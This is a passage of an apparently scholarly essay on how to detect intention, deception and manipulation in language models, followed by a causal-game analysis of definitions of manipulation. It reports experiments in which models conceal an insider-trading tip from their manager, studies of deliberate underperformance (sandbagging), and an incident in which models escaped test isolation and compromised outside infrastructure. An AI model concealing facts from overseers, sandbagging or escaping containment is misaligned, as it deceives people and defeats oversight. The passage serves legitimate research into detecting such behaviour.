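Shkolnikov avoids the randomness of sampled answers by measuring a model's preference between answers before it gives one. His single-author preprint from September 2026 tests two models with publicly available weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He adds the probabilities that a model assigns to a truthful and a misleading answer, then calculates the misleading answer's share of their total. If the truthful answer has probability 0.1 and the misleading one 0.3, the preference for concealment is 0.3/0.4 = 75%.

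Much of the work uses a scenario about insider trading. A trading system called Alpha gets a confidential tip about a merger, buys shares and makes a profit. Its manager, Amy, then asks about the trade, for example whether any non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of the trade, while in the other she has already seen the tip. In both, Alpha's report does not affect its profit.

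The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 points higher for Qwen, when Amy didn't already know. These are averages, and the results differed greatly depending on how the question was framed.

| Honest answer to the question | Effect for Gemma | Effect for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 59 points | 25 points |
| "No" | 8 points | 1 point |

Shkolnikov concludes that what the recipient knows affects a model's preference even when no money is at stake. The effect has the same direction in all four cells. Still, if a model concealed the tip only to keep Amy from knowing about it, its preference should not depend much on whether concealment requires answering "yes" or "no". Part of the effect might also arise because the sentence saying that Amy knows repeats that Alpha received the tip, which could make the truthful answer more likely even if the model took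 no account of Amy.

The experiment also differs from the test for behavioural intention because it makes misleading Amy impossible, whereas the test guarantees her ignorance and checks whether the model still conceals the tip. A follow-up comes closer to this. In one condition, Amy has no record of where the trade came from, has closed the matter and won't read the report, so she stays ignorant whatever Alpha writes. If the model conceals the tip to keep her ignorant, it should have less reason to conceal it here. However, the first run failed the checks on whether the models had understood the scenario, and the revised version didn't establish that the change in Amy's beliefs explains the original effect.

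Shkolnikov also tested whether the models conceal the tip for profit, by telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns and varying whether concealment would preserve its gains or forfeit them. If a model were pursuing this objective, the instruction should make it conceal more in the first case and less in the second. When the honest answer was "yes", the instruction increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen if concealment preserved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points if concealment forfeited them. The instruction increased concealment in all eight comparisons across models, framings and payoffs, so the stated objective doesn't explain the behaviour.

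He calls this result exploratory because the models didn't reliably pass checks of whether they understood how the report would affect the gains. They may have ignored the payoff or misread it. A model that takes concealment to be profitable will conceal more when told to seek profit, even if concealment actually lowers profit.

The models also needed more than a motive to settle on concealment. Giving them an objective and circumstances in which concealment would serve it had much less effect than also telling them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The gap remained large, at about 36 and 29 points, when the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it stated an answer. He had not preregistered this experiment, and he notes that it doesn't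 rule out that the models can work out a deceptive strategy themselves.

A further experiment shows why he measures preferences and not just answers. The models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. They usually preferred the true answer, but an external random selector, with no access to the truth or to the models' preferences, chose which answer to return. About 53% of the returned answers were false. Ordinary sampling can have the same effect, but less often. It left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. A false report may therefore be one that the model ranked below the true one, in which case we can't infer from it that the model intended to mislead anyone.

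### Believing a prompt or playing along

In all these tests, the experimenter assumes that the model believes the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question this assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They describe a prompt that casts a model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has a reason to deny it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but also described its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. An author doesn't deceive anyone by writing a lie for a character, so it is unclear whether Gemini meant to deceive anybody.

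But role-play isn't always so easy to recognise. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked after the White House prompt and others like it, though. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was being honest when it called itself Qwen, even though it says otherwise without the prompt.

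When a test guarantees an outcome only by telling the model it will happen, the model's reply may not show whether it believed this. GPT-4 may have believed that an ambulance was coming, or it may have treated the sentence as part of a story or as a hint that the user wanted a direct answer about aspirin, and its reply is consistent with all three.

According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we can assume that it wants food or safety. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Its beliefs also change easily from one context to another. In a conversation, all its actions are statements, so when two statements conflict, we have no other behaviour to show us which one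 it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying models that also act, such as software agents, may help, because their actions can contradict what they say.

A system's actions alone may not show whose goal it is pursuing, though. Shkolnikov describes a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside infrastructure. The test had set the goal, and the program running the models kept prompting them to continue. He therefore considers the incident strong evidence of what the models could do, but not of any malice of their own.

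Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raise similar doubts about research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't want. In the 1970s, researchers thought they had taught apes to use language, until one of them reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the apes' signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that experimenters now prompt language models similarly. For instance, a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that they did. That result doesn't rule out the less alarming explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

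They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. On this view, we can learn from the banana game what a character in a prompt intends, but the model itself may intend nothing further. Shkolnikov tried to separate the character's intentions from the model's by telling the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive a score of their own. Both incentives affected their answers, but their own score had more influence than Alpha's profits (about 6 points against 1 for Gemma, and 11 against 3 for Qwen). This result is also exploratory, partly because the two stakes weren't comparable. The prompt also supplied the score, so preferring it needn't reflect a goal the model already had.

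We could accept this and say that the model intends whatever its current role intends. That would often be enough to predict what it will do next, and a user misled by a model is no better off because the model was playing a role. But we still would not know whether the model would behave the same way in a different role.

### Asking models about their intentions

Asking a model why it did something is not a reliable way to learn its intentions, because models can report earlier choices that never existed. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so a model was in the same state each time and no particular choice could have existed yet. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one, and their answers were spread across all ten. They also gave reasons for choices they had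 only just made. When the prompt assigned a secret choice, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it, so they can also report a choice that does exist.

Reports of intention can also be wrong because the internal states they depend on have been altered. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When the researchers also added the concept of that word to the model's earlier internal activity, it answered that the word was intentional. The answer therefore depends on earlier internal states as well as on the transcript, so it isn't purely invented. But it was still false, because the researchers had inserted both the word and a false memory of intending it.

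A model's stated reasons don't always change along with its behaviour. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies language models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. One change to the prompt raised the share of bidding plans that discussed opponents from 27.8% to 42.7%, and bids moved a further $0.76 away from the item's value. Across prompts, though, changes in the models' language did not track changes in their bids. A model's stated plan did predict the direction of its individual bid. Plans may therefore help us predict what a model will do but be a poor guide to what a new prompt changed.

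Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, instead infer intention from the pattern of a model's mistakes. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another. Some lists contained an unbroken chain of contacts and others had a missing link. Their "deceptive intention" score is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's accuracy on unbroken chains to its accuracy on broken ones, corrected for any general preference for "yes" or "no". For example, if those accuracies are 90% and 45%, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. A second score, for "deceptive behaviour", measures how often the model gets a hard question wrong but answers an easier question about the same fact correctly.

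Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is conclusive alone, since the first could reflect a systematic error and the second a lack of ability, but they consider high values on both to be strong evidence of deception. However, a model that checks short chains correctly and assumes that long ones are unbroken, because it can't keep track of them, would score highly on both without wanting anyone to believe anything. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection, and adds that Wu and colleagues don't show how misleading the user would benefit the model. Wu and colleagues also don't vary what a false answer would achieve, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model answered falsely in order to achieve it.

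*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests for manipulation without trying to measure intention. It reports conversations between language models and people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India about public policy, finance and health, including some decisions with real stakes. It records how often the models use manipulative cues, how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, and whether particular cues are associated with those changes. We can learn from these measurements that a model uses a manipulative technique and that the technique works, but not whether the model uses it because it works.

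### What a change of prompt can show about a reason

The behavioural definition suggests a way to test for intention in such conversations. Suppose a model selling insurance keeps telling customers, falsely, that the offer ends tonight. We could tell it that a customer has already bought the policy. To check whether it is responding to that outcome or just to the mention of a purchase, we could compare a customer who is thinking about buying with one who is not eligible to buy. Three simple explanations of the false deadline predict different results.

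| Why the model mentions the deadline | Customer has already bought | Customer is thinking about buying | Customer can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get the sale | stops | continues | stops |
| By reflex, unless someone mentions buying | stops | stops | stops |
| By habit, whatever the customer says | continues | continues | continues |

If the model nearly always follows the pattern in the first row across many conversations with varied wording, that is evidence that it mentions the deadline to get the sale. A single conversation with a customer who has already bought can't distinguish the first row from the second. The translation request had the same problem.

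If the model keeps mentioning the deadline in every case, it may still intend to make the sale and simply have no reason to stop. We could check this by giving it a reason to keep its messages short. We also can't tell from these conversations whether the model would have had another reason to mention the deadline if the sale had been certain from the start. The same problem arises with Larry, who went out for a haircut but would otherwise have gone out for a soda.

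Even the first pattern has another explanation. Salespeople stop mentioning a deadline once they have made the sale, and a model that learned to write like them might stop at the same point without considering what its words would achieve. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may merely have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. An equivalent test for the insurance seller would use a situation that salespeople rarely write about, such as a customer who would be put off by a deadline. A model that mentions the deadline to get the sale should leave it out, while one that is copying salespeople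 will probably mention it anyway.

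## Candidate definitions of manipulation from the same parts

If a model mentions a false deadline in order to get a sale, it intends to make the sale, but so does an honest salesperson. A definition of manipulation therefore has to add something to intention. Six cases help test the possible additions.

- A teacher explains long division so that a pupil will get the answer right.
- A seller tells a buyer that a roof is sound, knowing that it leaks, and she buys the house.
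- Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing, feels guilty anyway, and cancels.
- Felix doesn't want his sister Nora to fly. He sends her true reports of recent plane crashes as though they were ordinary news, and she stays at home.
- Omar is on a diet. A friend puts a cake in front of him and says she is trying to make him give in. He still thinks he shouldn't eat it, but he does.
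- The seller tells the same lie to another buyer, who doesn't believe him and leaves.

Barnhill describes the guilt trip in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, and Carroll and colleagues mention the plane crashes. Most people would say that the teacher doesn't manipulate anyone and that Felix does. Janice's father and Omar's friend are harder to judge because they hide nothing.

### Intending the target's decision

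The simplest candidate keeps only the first clause of the causal definition of deception.

> Plain influence: the agent intentionally causes the target's decision in setting e.

This already includes two of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues use to compare notions of manipulation, incentives and intent. An agent can intentionally cause a decision only if the decision affects its utility, which gives it an incentive. Carroll and colleagues think incentives matter for prevention because they expect training rewards to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may not act on its incentive, and one with random settings could manipulate someone by chance.

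Requiring intent excludes such accidents. It also excludes a system that does something covert, harmful and profitable once, while trying out random actions. But even if we could measure intent, we would have to decide how much to require.

The plain influence definition would count teaching as manipulation. In a version of Sahbane and colleagues' betting game where the signaller never gains from a wrong bet, naming the true number earns the signaller 1, while always naming the next number up earns 0. If the correct bet were guaranteed, always naming the next number up would also earn 1. The honest signaller therefore intentionally causes the target's bet, just as a teacher intentionally causes a pupil's correct answer.

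Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulative. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and a student may well have asked for that change. Intentional influence also includes taking someone's wallet at gunpoint, which is coercion.

We might try to fix this by adding harm, another of the four axes. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. We can calculate this in a causal game that gives the target a utility. The pupil is better off because of what the teacher did, so with harm added, the teacher does not count as a manipulator.

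Harm doesn't reliably distinguish manipulation from honest advice, because honest advice can turn out badly and manipulation can help its target. In one of Barnhill's examples, a stubborn heart patient won't take his medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, though it benefits the patient. People also disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs and preferences are harmful, so adding harm to the definition would bring in those disagreements.

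### Adding a false belief

> Deceptive influence occurs when the agent intentionally causes the target's decision in e and the target has a false belief in e that the agent doesn't share.

This is the causal definition of deception. It covers the lying seller but not the teacher. Every case it covers is also a case of plain influence, but not the other way round, which fits the common view that deception is one kind of manipulation.

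Carroll and colleagues hold that view because people can manipulate others without giving them false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts that explain what deception has in common with other forms of manipulation. On these accounts, a deceiver tricks someone into a faulty belief, but a manipulator can also produce a faulty emotion, such as unwarranted guilt, or draw too much attention to something unimportant. So the seller and Janice's father both produce faulty mental states, though of different kinds.

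Deceptive influence is therefore too narrow to define manipulation. Janice can feel too guilty without being wrong about anything, and Omar knows what is in the cake. The definition also keeps a fault it had as a definition of deception, since it would count the landlord as manipulating his tenant even though the landlord doesn't know the tenant is mistaken about rents.

If the reports lead Nora to overestimate the risk, Felix has deceived her with true statements. If she knows the odds but is frightened anyway, she has no false belief in the ordinary sense. In both cases, the behavioural definition counts her as believing that her plane will crash, because she stays at home. Clara likewise counted as believing it would rain because she took an umbrella.

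### Adding unawareness

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call manipulation "hidden influence", which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll and colleagues make covertness the last of their four axes and think manipulation probably requires it, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

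The unawareness might merely obtain, or the agent might intend it.

> Hidden influence: the agent intentionally causes the target's decision in e, and the target is unaware of the influence in e.

> Intentionally hidden influence means that, in e, the agent intentionally causes the target's decision and also intentionally causes her to be unaware of the influence.

Awareness needs its own variable in the model. We can't define it by behaviour, as the causal definition of deception does with belief, because a target may know that someone is trying to influence them and still give in. Suppose Janice would have felt just as guilty if her father had only been expressing a real fear. Her behaviour then doesn't depend on whether he is trying to influence her, so a behavioural definition would count her as unaware even if she knows that he is. Asking people is also unreliable. Carroll and colleagues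 point out that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

We also have to decide what the target must be unaware of. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) favours a broad definition of subliminal techniques that lists three possibilities: the attempt to influence her, how the influence works, and its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. If she must be unaware of the attempt itself, the hidden influence definition doesn't count the lying seller as manipulative, because buyers know that sellers want to sell. If it is enough that she doesn't know how the influence works, the definition includes the seller but also the system that orders maths exercises, since few students know how it chooses them.

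Requiring the agent to intend the unawareness avoids this dilemma. If the exercises would work just as well once the system explained its method, the system gains nothing from the student's ignorance. The seller, however, relies on the buyer's ignorance, because the lie would fail if the buyer recognised it.

Felix's case shows how to test for this intention. Suppose that Nora staying at home is worth 10 to him, and that she would ignore the reports if she knew why he was sending them.

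| What Felix does | What Nora does | Value to Felix | If she were sure to stay at home | If she were sure to be unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | flies | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sends the reports and says why | flies | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sends the reports as ordinary news | stays at home | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Nora were guaranteed to stay at home, Felix would do just as well by saying nothing, so he intends her decision. If she were guaranteed to be unaware of his purpose, he would do just as well by sending the reports and saying why, so he intends her unawareness too. We have to test the two intentions separately, because if we guaranteed both outcomes together, guaranteeing her decision would be enough on its own, and minimality would remove her unawareness from the set. The reference policies must also include one in which Felix influences her in the same way but openly. If saying nothing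 were the only alternative, guaranteeing her unawareness would make no difference.

An agent with both intentions may still not be manipulating anyone. Suppose a friend invites you to dinner to get you to your own surprise party. She intends you to come and intends you not to know why she invited you, but you would have come even if she had told you. She would still keep the secret if you were certain to come. Felix, however, would have no reason to hide his purpose if Nora were certain to stay at home. The definition should therefore require the agent to hide the influence in order to bring about the decision.

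Neither version counts Janice's father or Omar's friend as a manipulator. Some authors focus instead on whether the manipulator's intentions are hidden or deniable. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three components of manipulation: an intention to change a decision, an incentive to change it, and a perceived ability to deny having done so. But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone is open about what he wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it isn't obvious that nagging must be deniable to work or to count as manipulation.

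### Bypassing the target's judgement

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. We can express this in a causal game by adding a variable for the target's judgement about what she should do. The agent's influence may then reach her decision either through this judgement or by a path that bypasses it.

> An agent's influence is bypassing if the agent intentionally causes the target's decision in e, and she would still have made that decision if her judgement had been as it would be under the reference policy.

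The lying seller doesn't bypass the buyer's judgement, because he relies on her to reason well from a false premise. If we held her judgement at what it would have been without the lie, she wouldn't buy the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, who thinks manipulators exploit our capacity to respond to reasons rather than bypass it.

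Omar's friend does bypass his judgement. Omar thinks he shouldn't eat the cake whether or not she tempts him, but the temptation changes what he does. Janice's father also bypasses her judgement if she cancels while still thinking she should go.

But bypassing someone's judgement can help her act on it. Suppose a smoker already thinks she should quit, and a graphic warning gets her to do it. Her decision has changed but her judgement hasn't, so the warning counts as manipulation. We could avoid this by requiring the decision to conflict with her judgement. The warning would then no longer count as manipulation, but the case of Omar's friend still would.

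With this change, the definition resembles half of the "Mistake Account" that the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 2025. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which is a faulty state of mind in trickery and a choice against one's own better judgement in pressure. Pressure may not always work this way, since Janice might decide that keeping the peace really is best.

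A looser reading of "bypassing reason" covers any influence that isn't rational. This includes more cases, but it also counts asking someone to imagine how she would feel if someone did to her what she is about to do to another person. Under the definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a system manipulates someone if it bypasses her deliberation or if she has adopted a faulty mental state. The paper acknowledges that this may be too broad, because it includes showing people images of the dangers of smoking.

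### Attempts that fail

The second buyer doesn't believe the seller, so she leaves. An agent can't intentionally cause a decision that the target doesn't make, so under all the definitions so far, the seller didn't manipulate her. Barnhill would accept this, because she thinks manipulating someone requires succeeding in affecting them. But we still need a way to describe his attempt, especially if we want to detect a system whose attempts usually fail.

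Suppose three in ten buyers trust the seller, a sale is worth 10 to him, and lying lowers his utility by 1. Lying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and keeping quiet is worth 0. If the trusting buyers were guaranteed to buy even if he kept quiet, keeping quiet would be worth 3, which is more than lying. He therefore intentionally causes the sale when the buyer is trusting. He can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart, so he lies to the suspicious ones for the same reason. This suggests a definition that works with any account of manipulation.

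> In setting e, the agent **attempts to manipulate** the target if it would manipulate her in some setting it can't distinguish from e.

The seller attempts to manipulate the suspicious buyer because, as far as he can see, she might be trusting. If he could see that she was suspicious and he lied to her out of habit, he wouldn't be attempting to manipulate her, because he couldn't make the sale in any setting consistent with what he saw.

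### Falling short of an ideal

Noggle's earlier account, from 1996, as Barnhill restates it, defines a manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account of manipulation but rejects it. Franklin and colleagues call the hidden-influence account the most influential.

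> The falling-short condition holds in e if the agent, in e or in a setting it can't distinguish from e, intentionally causes the target to have a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the ideal.

This definition doesn't require the agent to aim at any decision, so it covers the woman who lies to comfort her dying father. It also requires less than Noggle's wording suggests, because the agent must intend the state of mind but needn't intend it to be faulty. The seller wants the buyer to believe that the roof is sound, and he would be just as happy if that belief were true. Whether a manipulator must also intend the fault is a separate question.

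The definition needs a function that gives the ideal state of mind for each setting, and causal games don't include one. This is easy to add for beliefs, because the ideal is the truth and the model already contains the facts, but someone has to specify the ideal desires and emotions.

More causal detail would not remove the need for an ideal. Barnhill compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing buyers around with a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window. In both cases, the smell creates a desire that leads to a purchase, and the seller profits. We could model the two cases with the same arrows, functions and utilities, so any definition that used only these would treat them alike. Barnhill thinks only the homeowner is manipulative, because a pleasant smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie but not a house.

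It also matters whose ideal the model contains, and Noggle uses the influencer's. Barnhill supposes that Janice's father thinks her guilt is excessive, and contrasts him with a father who makes his daughter feel guilty for embezzling money. The second father thinks the guilt is appropriate, so he isn't manipulating her. But if Janice's father sincerely believed that children should feel guilty for worrying their parents, his guilt trip wouldn't be manipulation either.

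This choice works even less well for a recommender. Its utility depends on whether people watch, but its model needn't represent how much they ought to want to watch. If it doesn't, the recommender can't manipulate anyone under this version of the definition. Guaranteeing outcomes also wouldn't reveal the influencer's ideal, since a father who thinks the guilt is excessive and one who thinks it is deserved may want the same result and use the same words to get it.

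According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers ask whether the state of mind is objectively faulty. Under that test, the modeller would have to decide how much fear of flying is appropriate, or how interested in politics a user should be. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem for definitions of harm. Some researchers compare how users change with how they would have changed without the recommender, but this still involves a value judgement if users would have become more polarised without it.

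The ideal could also be the target's own. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. This is probably the most practical choice for a recommender, because neither the company nor the modeller has to say what users should want. We would have to record the ideal beforehand, in case the influence changes it. But some people's ideals make them easy to manipulate. If Janice thinks a good daughter never worries her parents, her guilt meets her own ideal, so her father can exploit it without this counting as manipulation.

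### Where the definitions disagree

In the table below, a target counts as unaware if she doesn't know how the influence works. The ideal in the last column is the influencer's. Janice's father, Felix, and Omar's friend each think the response they produce is excessive.

| Case | Plain influence | Deceptive | Hidden | Intentionally hidden | Bypassing | Falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
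| Teacher | yes | no | if the pupil doesn't know the method | no | no | no |
| Lying seller | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Open guilt trip | yes | no | no | no | if she cancels against her judgement | yes |
| Plane crashes | yes | if she misjudges the risk | yes | yes | if fear overrides her judgement | yes |
| Open temptation | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Failed lie | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

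If we also count attempts, the answers for the failed lie become the same as those for the successful one.

Barnhill would dispute the last column's answer for the lying seller, because she doesn't think simply lying to someone is manipulation. She modifies Noggle's account to exclude lying and overpowering someone's will. She accepts this may seem ad hoc, and suggests that lying may fit the core concept of manipulation even though we have a separate word for it. If so, the disagreement is mostly about words, and we lose little by counting the seller's lie as manipulation.

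The guilt trip matters more, because if it is manipulation, then manipulation needn't be covert. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits Janice. She hasn't been persuaded, because her father hasn't convinced her that the trip is a bad idea. She hasn't been coerced either, because she could still go, and coercion, on the definition Carroll and colleagues cite, leaves only one acceptable option. Franklin and colleagues mention guilt trips as a reason to treat covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation rather than part of its definition.

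We could say instead that her father manipulates her by putting pressure on her. Suppose the trip is worth 5 to Janice and her guilt would reduce this by 8, to −3, so she cancels. But a shop that raises its prices also makes an option worse, and nobody calls that manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, so pressure counts only when it is aimed at such a weakness. This covers both the seller and Janice's father, but it doesn't explain what they have in common. On Noggle's 1996 account, both manipulate because they produce a state of mind that falls short of an ideal.

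Open temptation is the least clear of the six cases. Barnhill discusses an example of Rudinow's in which a woman seduces her husband to keep him from his poker game, and admits it when he accuses her. Rudinow and Barnhill both see this as manipulation, and Barnhill explains that people commonly regard sexual desire as a weakness. Omar's appetite for cake is similar, but he knows what his friend is doing and can push the plate away. The answer in the last column also depends on what his friend thinks of his diet. If she thinks the diet is silly and his appetite is healthy, she can offer the same cake in the same words without manipulating him.

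## Whether the manipulative means is itself intended

Some of these candidate definitions require the agent to intend the target's state of mind as well as the target's decision. This requirement might separate the helpful recommender from the addictive one, since both intend the user to watch but bring this about in different ways. An agent that intends an end also intends its means, so if the addictive recommender makes the user crave more content in order to keep her watching, it should count as intending the craving.

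### Adding craving to the recommender

Ward and colleagues' model has no variable between the content and the user's watching. The extension below adds one for whether she craves more. Neither the extension nor its numbers are in their paper. Addictive content always makes her crave more, and other content never does. If she craves more, she always watches. Otherwise, she watches only if the content matches her preference and she is in the mood, which she is on 80% of evenings. The recommender can't tell which evenings those are.

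The addictive policy earns 1 and the helpful policy earns 0.8. Suppose we guarantee that the viewer craves more on the evenings when she isn't in the mood. The helpful policy then earns 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which matches the addictive policy. If the guarantee left out any of those evenings, the helpful policy would earn less than 1, so the guarantee is minimal. The addictive recommender therefore intentionally causes craving on those evenings, as a means of getting her to watch.

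The helpful policy never intentionally causes craving, because nobody craves anything under it. Its means is suiting the user's taste. Suppose we add a variable for whether the content does so, and compare the helpful policy with showing everyone comedy, which earns 0.4. If drama fans were guaranteed content that suited them when they were in the mood, showing everyone comedy would earn 0.8, as much as the helpful policy. The helpful recommender therefore intends to suit their taste, unlike the addictive one.

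The definition also distinguishes craving from side effects of the same content. Suppose addictive content makes the user go to bed late. If she were sure to go to bed late anyway, the helpful policy would still earn only 0.8, so the recommender doesn't intend her to go to bed late.

This is the best result so far for a definition based on the agent's reasons. The two policies have the same goal, but the definition distinguishes them by what each relies on to reach it. It doesn't show that craving is a worse means than taste, so someone has to add that judgement, as with the falling-short definition.

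### The choice of reference policy

In Ward and colleagues' own version, comparing the addictive policy with the helpful one reveals no intention, because both earn 1. But this comparison isn't enough, since a salesman who could have sold a car honestly, but lies because he is indifferent between the two, still intends the buyer to believe the lie. It is better to compare the addictive policy with comedy for everyone, which earns ½, or 1 if drama fans are sure to crave more.

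The comparison affects when the recommender counts as intending the craving, even if the addictive policy does strictly better. The table uses the version where users are in the mood on 80% of evenings.

| Reference policy | Expected utility | Evenings on which we must guarantee craving to raise it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive content for drama fans, comedy for comedy fans | 0.9 | a comedy fan is not in the mood (10%) |
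| Helpful | 0.8 | the user is not in the mood (20%) |
| Comedy for everyone | 0.4 | the user is a drama fan, or a comedy fan who is not in the mood (60%) |
| Always the wrong genre | 0 | all (100%) |

A drama fan is in the mood for a drama, and the recommender shows her something addictive. When the helpful policy is the reference, the recommender doesn't intentionally make her crave more, because she would have watched the drama anyway. It does so intentionally if the reference policy is to show everyone comedy. Ward and colleagues count an effect as intended if at least one reference policy gives that result, so adding policies to the reference set can add intentions but never remove them.

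A company accused of manipulation would therefore prefer a small reference set. If the only alternative in it is a competitor's recommender that is just as addictive, that alternative also earns 1, and the company's system counts as intending nothing. Carroll and colleagues face a similar problem when they ask how users would have changed without a recommender. "Without a recommender" could mean random recommendations, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all, and they find no agreed answer. The reference set should at least include a policy that produces no craving and earns less than the actual one, since otherwise we can't see what the craving contributes.

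Such a policy explains why the recommender chose addictive content over something worse. In the version where both policies earn 1, it doesn't explain why the recommender chose addictive content over helpful content, because its utility favoured neither. We can still say the recommender intentionally made users crave more, but not that it preferred to do so.

### Leaving craving out of the model

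If the model has no variable for craving, we can't guarantee craving, and the recommender can't intend it. The original model has no such variable, and folds whatever happens in the user's mind into the function that turns addictive content into watching. If we let the guarantees cover the recommender's own decision, we could say that it intends to show addictive content, but only in the sense that an agent intends any decision that does better than an alternative. The teacher intends to explain long division in the same sense. The word "addictive" makes no difference, since the calculation would be the same if the modeller had labelled the content "type 3".

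Choosing a different causal model doesn't change the recommender, its users or its training. So a finding that the recommender had no manipulative intention means little if the causal model could not represent one.

Adding the variable isn't enough either, because the result also depends on how its arrows are drawn. Suppose matching content stops working, so that users watch exactly when they crave more. In one model, craving causes watching, while in another, the content holds the user's attention directly and craving is a by-product. Craving and watching are the same in both models under every policy, and the helpful policy earns 0 in both.

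If we guarantee craving, the helpful policy earns 1 in the model where craving causes watching, so the recommender intends the craving. In the model where craving is a by-product, the helpful policy still earns 0, and the recommender intends only the watching. Defenders of the recommender could insist on the second model, and nothing observed under any of the recommender's policies could show which model is right.

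### The closeness problem

This difficulty also arises in debates about the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving something good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In the standard example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the doctrine think only the tactical bomber's action can be permissible.

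*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reports an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. He could therefore claim that he intends them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will die.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that the bomber does intend the civilians' deaths, because killing them is his chosen way of making them seem dead. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result if we draw arrows from the deaths to the appearance of death and from there to the enemy's surrender, since he would have no reason to bomb the civilians if they were sure to die anyway. It makes no difference that he would have settled for the appearance, because an agent can always do without a means if it gets the end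 some other way. A robot that fetches coffee wouldn't need beans if coffee could be made without them, but it still intends to get the beans.

The simple reply doesn't cover every case. Philippa Foot, whom Fischer and colleagues quote, describes a party trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", and most people would agree. But his death wouldn't clear the way out. If he were sure to die and his body stayed where it was, they would still need the dynamite.

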